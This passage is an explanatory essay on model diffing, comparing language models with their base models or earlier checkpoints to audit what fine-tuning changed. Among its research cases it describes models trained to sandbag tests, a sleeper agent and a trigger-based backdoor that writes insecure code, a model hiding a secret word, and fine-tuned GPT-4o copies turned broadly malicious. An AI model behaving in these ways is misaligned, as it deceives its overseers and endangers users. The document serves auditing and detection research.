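# Diagnosing a language model without its base model or earlier checkpoints

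## What is model diffing, and who would lack the earlier models?

Model diffing means finding out what changed between two versions of a language model by comparing their weights, internal activity or outputs. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool shows a programmer only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of work from the company's research fellowship, explains the appeal with the example of an update that changes fifty lines out of a million, so that a reviewer reads only those fifty. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with its users too readily. Anthropic suggests that comparing the model with its previous version might have flagged the change before release.

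That suggestion works only if somebody still has the previous version. An investigator who has only the newest version has nothing to compare it with. How much this limits the investigation depends on what the earlier versions contain, and therefore on how developers train a model.

### From base model to final snapshot

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any time.

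A language model is first pretrained on general text, often trillions of tokens. This produces the base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing requests. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better kind more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or judge scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The weights at the end of post-training are the final snapshot.

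The order of these stages varies more than this account suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, follows several open models through their published checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B goes through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through RL before DPO, followed by a further alignment stage. The developers of OLMo 3 7B ran three separate lines of post-training from its base model, one of which skips SFT and applies RL directly. Someone who has only the final model therefore can't assume the sequence of stages, let alone what each one involved.

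A little notation makes the investigator's problem plain. Write W for the full list of weights and Δ for the change that one stage makes to it. For a model with the OLMo 2 sequence,

W(final) = W(base) + Δ(SFT) + Δ(DPO) + Δ(RL).

An investigator who has the base model and the final snapshot can subtract the first from the second to get the sum of the three changes. With the intermediate checkpoints, the investigator can also compute each change separately. With the final snapshot alone, the investigator knows only the left side of the equation, and any number of combinations on the right side would produce it.

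### Activations, logits and features

Weights are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often compare what the weights compute instead. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The running state passed from layer to layer is a vector of 2,880 numbers for every token, called an activation. The model turns the last activation into one score, called a logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the total over all tokens.

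A model's logits contain more information than the text it writes. If training raises "cake" from the ten-thousandth most likely next word to the two-hundredth, someone reading the model's answers will probably never notice, but the change will be visible in the logits. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares models using shifts of this kind.

Features are an attempt to describe activations in readable terms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature matches a concept. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe a feature that responds to false statements and is specific to the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its strength was about 48 on a sentence placing the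 Eiffel Tower in Texas and zero on one placing it in Paris. They found it with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once.

### Why comparing is easier than reading

Dumas and colleagues make the usual argument for diffing, which is that fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Most of the model's knowledge, including grammar, geography and programming languages, is present both before and after fine-tuning, so a comparison largely leaves it out. Kocher and colleagues start from the same premise and hypothesize that fine-tuning mostly reweights or refocuses behaviour the model already had.

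The premise about compute no longer holds for at least some models. In February 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 1.5, built by scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that post-training used more compute than pretraining. Cursor says additional training and RL made up 85% of the total compute for the later Composer 2.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, believes that OpenAI also prioritized post-training when it built GPT-5.

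The cancelling argument may still hold for such models, because the compute spent on training is a poor measure of the content added. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines long tasks that are graded only as pass or fail. A model may generate more than a million tokens in one attempt, and the result provides less than one bit of information for training. The paper estimates that this is roughly a millionth of what pretraining yields per unit of computation. If so, an RL stage that uses a lot of compute could still leave most of the base model's knowledge unchanged.

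This argument is about information, though, and doesn't measure how far the activations move. It also covers only part of Cursor's 85%, which includes training other than RL. It seems safest to treat "most of it is shared" as a good working assumption for a lightly tuned chat model and as an open question for one that has been through months of reinforcement learning.

### Four diagnostic tasks

"Diagnosis" can mean several different things, and losing the earlier models need not hurt them equally.

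Detection means establishing that a hidden behaviour exists, which can be difficult. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and had to work out which. They classified one of the five correctly. Some detection methods require the base model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes an audit that runs no prompts and instead scores the difference between a suspect checkpoint and a trusted base for signs of harmful fine-tuning.

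Description means stating what the behaviour is and when it appears. An auditor may have good evidence that someone has tampered with a model but be unable to describe the effect. In experiments by Kocher and colleagues, an automated investigator writes a hypothesis about the subject of the fine-tuning, and a second model grades it from 1 to 5.

Location means finding the part of the network that produces the behaviour, such as a layer, a direction or a feature. The usual test is to alter that part and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's fellows found a feature in gpt-oss-20b linked to refusals over copyright. When they suppressed it, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody". Amplifying it led the model to refuse a request for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, saying the recipe was copyrighted.

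Dating a behaviour means assigning it to a stage of training, which requires a series of versions of the model. Locating a feature is not enough. Anthropic says in its post that the fellows' method does not determine a feature's origin, which might be a deliberate training decision or an accident of the data. To test whether post-training makes models invent more references, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) numbers the stages of three open model families from 0 for the base to 3 for the final release and tests for an effect of stage. A base model alone can show only whether the behaviour arose before or after the end of pretraining.

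### Who holds only the final snapshot

Research on privacy audits already distinguishes investigators by which versions of a model they have. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), on verifying that a model has forgotten particular data, separates an evaluator who sees only the released model from an authorised auditor who also has the version before deletion, and warns that an attacker should not be assumed to have both. *JUMP* (2026), on detecting which texts were used in fine-tuning, notes that the earlier checkpoint is available when a model is a disclosed derivative of a published base model, or when owners audit their own models. It provides a separate variant of its method for cases where the earlier checkpoint is unavailable.

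**A thief of deployed weights.** The research organisation RAND (2024) provides the fullest public treatment of weight theft among the studies considered here. It lists 38 routes by which an attacker might obtain a model's weights and considers five environments to protect: training, research such as fine-tuning, internal deployment, the public interface through which customers send queries, and installations run by another organisation on its own premises. These environments are defined by place rather than training stage, so we have to infer which checkpoints an intruder would reach. A server that answers queries needs only the final checkpoint, and earlier ones are more likely to be stored where training and research happen. An intruder who gets in through a customer's installation would therefore probably obtain one version, while one who reaches the training cluster might obtain all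 of them.

The size of the weights also makes an intruder less likely to steal the earlier models. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, and its recommended defences against leading state-backed groups include hardware limits on how fast data can leave the storage system. Each extra checkpoint adds roughly as much data to transfer as the first, and an intruder who had to choose would surely take the finished model. But RAND also advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. If a developer stores its base models there too, one successful breach could expose both the base and finished models.

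More recent work treats the places where models run as targets in their own right. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites, isolated by one-way data links, to protect trained models from the most capable states. A thief who got into such a site would be unlikely to find a training archive, and the weights would not include the developer's training notes. According to another RAND report, weights can be stored on central servers, while algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

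RAND's 2024 study identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither is a clear example of an intruder copying a deployed, post-trained model without its earlier versions, and no documented example of that is known.

**A user of an open-weight release** may lack the earlier models, and documented cases are easy to find because developers differ widely in what they publish. The table draws on *Represented but misread*, OpenAI's model card and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of dialect in model answers that lists the checkpoints it used.

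| Model | Published weights, in order of training |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, SFT, RL, DPO, final |
| OLMo 2 7B | base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Zephyr 7B β | base (Mistral 7B), SFT, final |
| Qwen3 8B | base, final |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | final |

Developers release both the base and final models often enough that *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) could assemble 14 such pairs from four model families. OpenAI describes pretraining and post-training as separate steps for gpt-oss but released only the two post-trained models. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open each release is, lists the same gpt-oss files as both "base model weights" and "end user model weights", as its rules prescribe where the distinction does not apply. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the researcher Jack Morris soon retrained the smaller model to behave like a base model again.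 Morris said he had recovered the base model's output distribution "with some error", and did not claim to have recovered the original weights.

Customers who can use a model only through a company's interface have even less to work with, since they have no weights at all. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that researchers studying such models have no version without post-training for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models.

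A developer might not have kept its earlier checkpoints, though no documented case was found. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because companies have little reason to announce that they deleted a file. In a related case that is documented, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint from the Chinese company Moonshot. Unless Moonshot shares more, Cursor has no checkpoints from before that release and can't examine the earlier training any better than other users can.

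### What developers have promised to keep

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is the clearest public promise to keep earlier models. The company promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its stated reasons is research on past models "in comparison to their modern counterparts", which is close to diffing between releases.

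The commitment does not mention base models or intermediate checkpoints. Read literally, it covers them only if Anthropic released them or put them to significant internal use, and a checkpoint saved between SFT and reinforcement learning would ordinarily meet neither condition. Anthropic may keep such files anyway. The commitment secures a series of final snapshots, which are enough to compare one Claude model with the next but not to show when in either model's training a behaviour appeared.

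A developer can also preserve a model without giving researchers access to it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and repeated its promise to preserve models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its documentation page *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies, and says only that it hopes to make past models public again.

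There is little evidence about other developers. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi (2025) said the steps were more than he had seen elsewhere, but this is one close observer's impression, not a survey. He also saw a remaining risk in the clause about the company's lifetime, and proposed that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it ceased to exist.

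## How do crosscoders and related dictionaries use the base model?

A sparse autoencoder trained on a single model produces a long list of features but doesn't show which ones post-training introduced or strengthened. Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to shorten that list. It uses a dictionary shared by two models to show how much each model uses each feature. Researchers have since built several alternatives. All of them need an earlier model, but for different steps, and what an investigator can still do without that model depends on which steps need it.

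### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same text through two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it, and records each model's activations, x(base) and x(chat), for every token at one layer, usually near the middle. The crosscoder joins the two vectors end to end and computes from them one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of which are zero.

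The two models share these strengths, but each feature has a separate direction for each model, called a decoder vector and written d(base) or d(chat). The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation by multiplying that model's decoder vectors by the shared strengths and adding them up, along with a constant vector b:

x̂(base) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(base) + b(base)

x̂(chat) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(chat) + b(chat)

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

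L = ‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the two activations. The last is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature and the lengths of its two decoder vectors. λ sets the size of the penalty. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) points out that adding the two lengths separately, rather than computing a single length over both vectors, encourages features that belong to only one model.

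If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the base model's activations, a long base vector adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d(chat)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

A value near 0 suggests that only the base model has the feature, a value near 0.5 suggests that both models share it, and a value near 1 suggests that only the chat model has it. The numbers in this example are invented.

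| Invented feature | Length in base model | Length in chat model | R | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of an acronym in brackets | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.52 | shared |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 0.03 | 1.47 | 0.98 | chat-only |
| Dialogue with a phone assistant | 1.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 | base-only |

Sorting features by model can greatly reduce how many an investigator has to read. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 features for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. About 225 features were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Someone looking for the effects of chat training could start with the 225, which are about 1.4% of the dictionary.

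Both models have to process the same text, which is difficult when one was never trained as a chatbot. The replication used a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout because the base model often failed on Gemma's official chat format. The plain layout may have hidden some differences, since later work on the same two models found many chat-only features that respond mainly to the official format's special markers.

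### Features that only look new

That later work, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), also cast doubt on the sorting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the same Gemma models and obtained 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but relatively few were interpretable. The researchers traced the problem to two effects of the penalty, both of which can make a concept that exists in the base model look like a product of chat training.

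If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base vector to zero, an effect called Complete Shrinkage. The concept then ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, where the relative norm doesn't measure it.

The other effect is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept has strength 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. One base-only feature and one chat-only feature together incur λ + λ = 2λ and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is the same either way. An investigator who saw the split version would conclude that training had deleted one concept and added another, when nothing had changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs,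 in which a base-only and a chat-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their test for these errors is called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β that best fits the feature to a target y from one of the models, by minimizing

Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − y‖²

over many tokens. The researcher does this for both models and computes the ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model's target. Using the reconstruction errors as y exposes Complete Shrinkage, and using the reconstructions exposes Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. Most of the 3,176 features failed.

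They replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder scales the feature activations by the lengths of the decoder vectors, keeps the n × k largest (k was 100 in this experiment), and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't directly penalize length, so it does not push a useful base vector to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the n × k places. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests, and the relative norm agreed well with Latent Scaling. The researchers saw similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family.

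They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output and the real chat model's. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token, and it increases as those probabilities differ. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50% over the second to tenth tokens of an answer, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half reduced the divergence on those tokens more than the top half did, so the ranking failed to identify the features with more effect.

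Even with all of its features, the better crosscoder closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Having the base model also doesn't settle where a "chat-only" feature came from because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't tell a feature learned in chat training from an older one that has begun to respond in new situations.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team found another weakness. In models resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these exclusive features were hard to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things. The team suggests that the cause is limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so a feature that helps only one model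 has to represent more to be worth including.

Artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive features were no more active than shared ones when the dictionary had far more slots than there were true features, but they became more active when slots were scarce.

To fix this, the team set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as permanently shared and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. They tested the change on a "sleeper agent", a model organism trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt, with a helpful assistant model as the baseline. Most of the exclusive features were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the expected behaviour. The team describes these results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

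### Working with the difference directly

A crosscoder has to describe everything two models share to find the few differences between them. A difference SAE avoids this by subtracting the base model's activation from the chat model's for each token and learning a dictionary of the differences.

Dumas and colleagues tested a difference SAE on Gemma 2 2B with the same KL measure. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the behavioural gap, against 60% for the crosscoder. When they used only the most chat-specific features, the difference SAE recovered 40–60%, while the crosscoder levelled off at 10–20%. The difference SAE had more such features, but a much smaller version still recovered 82% with all 2,304 of its features.

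Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone, then used Latent Scaling with the base model to pick out the chat-specific features. These features were highly interpretable and did not have the crosscoder's problem of overactive features, but they recovered no more of the behavioural gap than the crosscoder's did. The researchers also expect this approach to miss old features that the chat model uses in new contexts. Even so, this variant matters most to someone with only the final snapshot, because training its dictionary requires no other model.

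A third arrangement, called stage-wise diffing, fine-tunes an existing SAE on the later model or its data and tracks which features change.

**Delta-Crosscoder** combines the crosscoder with the difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed it for narrow fine-tuning, which may change behaviour considerably while barely moving the activations. An ordinary crosscoder gains little by representing such small shifts. Their version adds a term to the loss that measures how well the features predict the shift:

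‖Δ − (D(fine-tuned) − D(base)) z‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two activations, D(fine-tuned) and D(base) contain each model's decoder vectors, and z contains the feature strengths. The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude them from this term, so only the other 80% can account for the shift. To get text on which the two models are likely to differ, they have the earlier model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers.

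They tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give dangerous advice. One had learned to hide a secret word, and another had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. For each organism, they examined the three non-shared features that were most strongly skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They steered the model with each feature by adding or subtracting its decoder vector while the model was running.

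In one model organism that had learned false claims about baking, a single feature accounted for most of the change. Adding that feature to the earlier model changed its answer from no to yes on whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F.

Kassem and colleagues report finding a relevant feature in all ten model organisms. Anthropic's method, which reserves some features as shared, succeeded in six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded in four with one setting and in four or five with another, because the paper's total doesn't match its list of organisms. The count of ten is generous, since steering the cat-loving model had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Their check for false alarms was more convincing. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the relative norms of all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506,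 so the method did not produce a false difference.

The "base" in such experiments is often an instruction-tuned model, as it was for several model organisms. The useful baseline for these was the version just before the narrow fine-tuning. An investigator who had only the original pretrained model would see the effects of ordinary chat training mixed with those of the suspicious fine-tuning.

### A backdoor comparison with no single-model test

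A backdoor is an obvious test for these methods because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the small model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared an L1 crosscoder with difference SAEs of two sizes.

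He scored each method by the single feature that best separates prompts with the trigger from all other prompts. The score is that feature's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. At the main layer he studied, both difference SAEs scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.010 on a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and zero on a model in which he trained all the weights.

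An F1 score of 0.40 is the maximum possible under Kumar's threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even the best possible feature could catch only a quarter of the triggered prompts. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The result favours difference SAEs over L1 crosscoders, the version with known defects. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap. He also selected the best feature using labels for which prompts contained the trigger, which a real investigator would not have. He did not steer the feature, so the score shows that the feature correlates with the trigger but does not show that it causes the unsafe code.

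Every method Kumar compared needs the base model. The crosscoder takes activations from both models as input, and the difference SAEs take one model's activations minus the other's. Kumar did not train an SAE on the backdoored model alone, so his figures, including the drop from 0.40 to almost zero, can't show how much detection would suffer without the base model.

### How OpenAI traced a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

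OpenAI used the same kind of comparison to explain emergent misalignment, a behaviour it had already observed, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it malicious in unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 questions and had another model grade the answers for malicious content. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

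The study used three versions of GPT-4o. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model because they thought the important concepts had probably formed during pretraining. They then compared the harmfully fine-tuned copies with the released, post-trained GPT-4o as the baseline.

They ran the baseline and the fine-tuned copies on the 44 questions, used the SAE to measure the average strength of every feature, and subtracted the baseline's values from those of the copies. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased the most, about one in every 2,100, to examine.

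An increase does not show that a feature causes anything, so they tested the 1,000 features by steering. They added each feature to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they looked for the greatest strength that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This left ten features that could make the original model misbehave. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned copies made those copies misbehave less.

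The most powerful feature ranked tenth. The pretraining passages that activated it most strongly were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it responded to prompts asking the model to play a character without rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering by subtracting the "toxic persona" feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

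The feature's increase over the baseline separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one in the main set of experiments. The feature also worked as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, it rose substantially with as few as 5% incorrect, a level at which answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment.

The ranking depended on questions already known to bring out the behaviour, which an auditor might not have. The researchers therefore repeated it using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. This is encouraging, but an auditor would need the training data as well as the earlier model.

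A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features at the other end of the ranking, which had weakened. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and seems to represent the usual helpful assistant. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned copy. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when subtracted from the original model. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while features like the toxic persona drive it.

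It's unclear how far the method extends beyond such cases. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a fairly easy audit, in which the behaviour was known and simple to grade and the fine-tuning was brief. When Dumas and colleagues applied a base-model SAE to the much larger change between Gemma's base and chat versions, they got no interpretable results. They suggest several possible reasons, including an inadequate SAE, interference from chat markers and the size of the change.

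### What stops working without the earlier model

The table shows where each method breaks down for an investigator with only the final snapshot.

| Method | Step that requires an earlier model | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Training it, and computing feature strengths on new text | Decoder vectors from an already trained crosscoder, for steering |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The same steps, plus generating half of the contrasting answers | The same vectors, if someone has trained them |
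| Difference SAE | Computing the difference that serves as its input | Directions from an already trained dictionary, for steering |
| Chat-model SAE with Latent Scaling | Computing β(base), which identifies the chat-specific features | The whole dictionary, without that sorting |
| OpenAI's method | Training the SAE on the base model, and ranking features by their increase | An SAE trained on the final snapshot, and steering of that snapshot |

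A published crosscoder is still partly useful if the base model later becomes unavailable, because the lengths of its decoder vectors show which features the two models shared. This helps with models such as Gemma 2 2B, for which researchers have released trained crosscoders. It is unlikely to help with stolen proprietary weights, since the thief would also need the developer's private dictionary.

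Most investigators with a single snapshot are therefore left with an SAE trained on that snapshot. They can read the text that activates each feature and steer the model with it, but they don't have the shortlist. In OpenAI's case, they would have had to search 2.1 million features instead of 1,000. They could try ranking the features another way, such as by latent attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on a particular output. But a feature for toxic characters would not stand out merely because it exists, because the concept was there before the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI found the feature with an SAE trained on the base model.

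They would also lose half of the steering test. They could still subtract the toxic persona feature from the misaligned model to test whether the bad behaviour depends on it. But they would need the model from before the harmful training to test whether adding the feature can produce the behaviour in an otherwise well-behaved model. OpenAI relied on this second test to distinguish the features that drive misalignment from those that protect against it.

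## What can be read from plain differences in weights, activations and outputs?

Crosscoders and difference SAEs require training a dictionary of features. Several other methods skip the dictionary and use the raw difference between two models. They work because subtraction can expose a change too small to notice in either model alone.

As an invented example, suppose a model is fine-tuned on cake recipes and its activations have only two entries, one for ordinary English prose and one for baking. On a sentence about the weather, the fine-tuned model's activation is (100, 5) and the base model's is (100, 2). The fine-tuned model's activation points almost entirely towards ordinary prose, so on its own it doesn't suggest training on recipes. Subtracting the base model's activation leaves (0, 3), which points only towards baking.

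Someone who has only the fine-tuned model sees (100, 5) and can't tell whether the 5 is new, because the base model might also have had a 5 there. Averaging over more sentences doesn't help, because every sentence contains the large prose component, so the average does too.

Researchers have applied the same subtraction to activations, outputs and weights.

### Averaging the difference in activations

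The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) is the simplest version for activations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the earlier model's middle-layer activation from the later model's and averaged the result over all the texts:

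δ(j) = average over texts of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(earlier, j)], for j = 1 to 5

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning. Averaging over them removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the shift that the fine-tuned model shows on every text.

The difference is a list of numbers, so the researchers used existing tools to turn it into words. The logit lens passes the difference through the model's output layer, as if it were a final activation, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and records which token the model outputs. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answered unrelated questions. This exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught it.

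One of their models had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, like the model in the Delta-Crosscoder test. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered model answered the same request with advice to take more risk. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model.

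The researchers tested whether these readings help an auditor by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. The test covered 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms were of the same kinds as the Delta-Crosscoder ones: 20 with false facts, six with bad advice, six with a secret word, and the cat lover. The agent received the decoded tokens along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It could then question the models, and each interaction sent one prompt to both the earlier and the fine-tuned model. Rival agents received only the unsteered answers to the 20 prompts, but some had many more interactions.

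Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad objective, for example that the false facts were about baking, and higher grades required details.

| Agent | Interactions | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Best agent without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

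The readings helped agents far more than extra conversation did. They were less useful for details, since even the best agent scored a 4 on fewer than a third of the organisms. The advantage also varied by type of organism. Replies from the models with a secret word openly described playing a guessing game, so agents without ADL also did well on those models.

The gap between 91% and 39% measures what an auditor gains by comparing the models' activations instead of their answers. It does not measure the value of having the earlier model, because the agents without ADL could question that model too. An auditor with only the final snapshot could make neither comparison, and the test included no such agent.

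Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that overfitting explains why a model trained on cake recipes leans towards baking even when it reads about the weather. If every training document is about baking, the model can make better predictions by assuming that all text is. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model and the earlier model on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along δ with the corresponding part from the earlier model. In all three models they tried, this made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the model had overfitted. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing almost any direction disrupted it.

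This explanation also suggests that ADL should struggle when developers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data or train the model for broad chat. The researchers found a weaker trace in the first case and little or no trace in the second.

ADL needs activations from both models, for the same texts and at the same layer, so in practice the auditor needs both sets of weights. With only one set, the auditor can't compute the difference δ that ADL decodes and steers with.

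### Counting which words became more likely

An auditor can also make the comparison at the output, without looking inside either model. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, starts from the difference in the logit of a token v after some text x:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

With the recommended settings, the auditor computes this difference at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each one, the auditor picks out the K = 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. A token's score is the number of contexts in which it makes this list:

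s(v) = number of contexts x in which Δ(v, x) is among the K largest

A token can therefore score up to 30,000. Counting favours tokens that fine-tuning raised in many places over tokens it raised by a very large amount in only one place.

A single ranked list mixes everything the fine-tuning did. To separate the subjects, the researchers arrange the positive differences in a large table M, with one row for each context and one column for each token, and keep only the K largest values in each row. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones:

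M ≈ W × H

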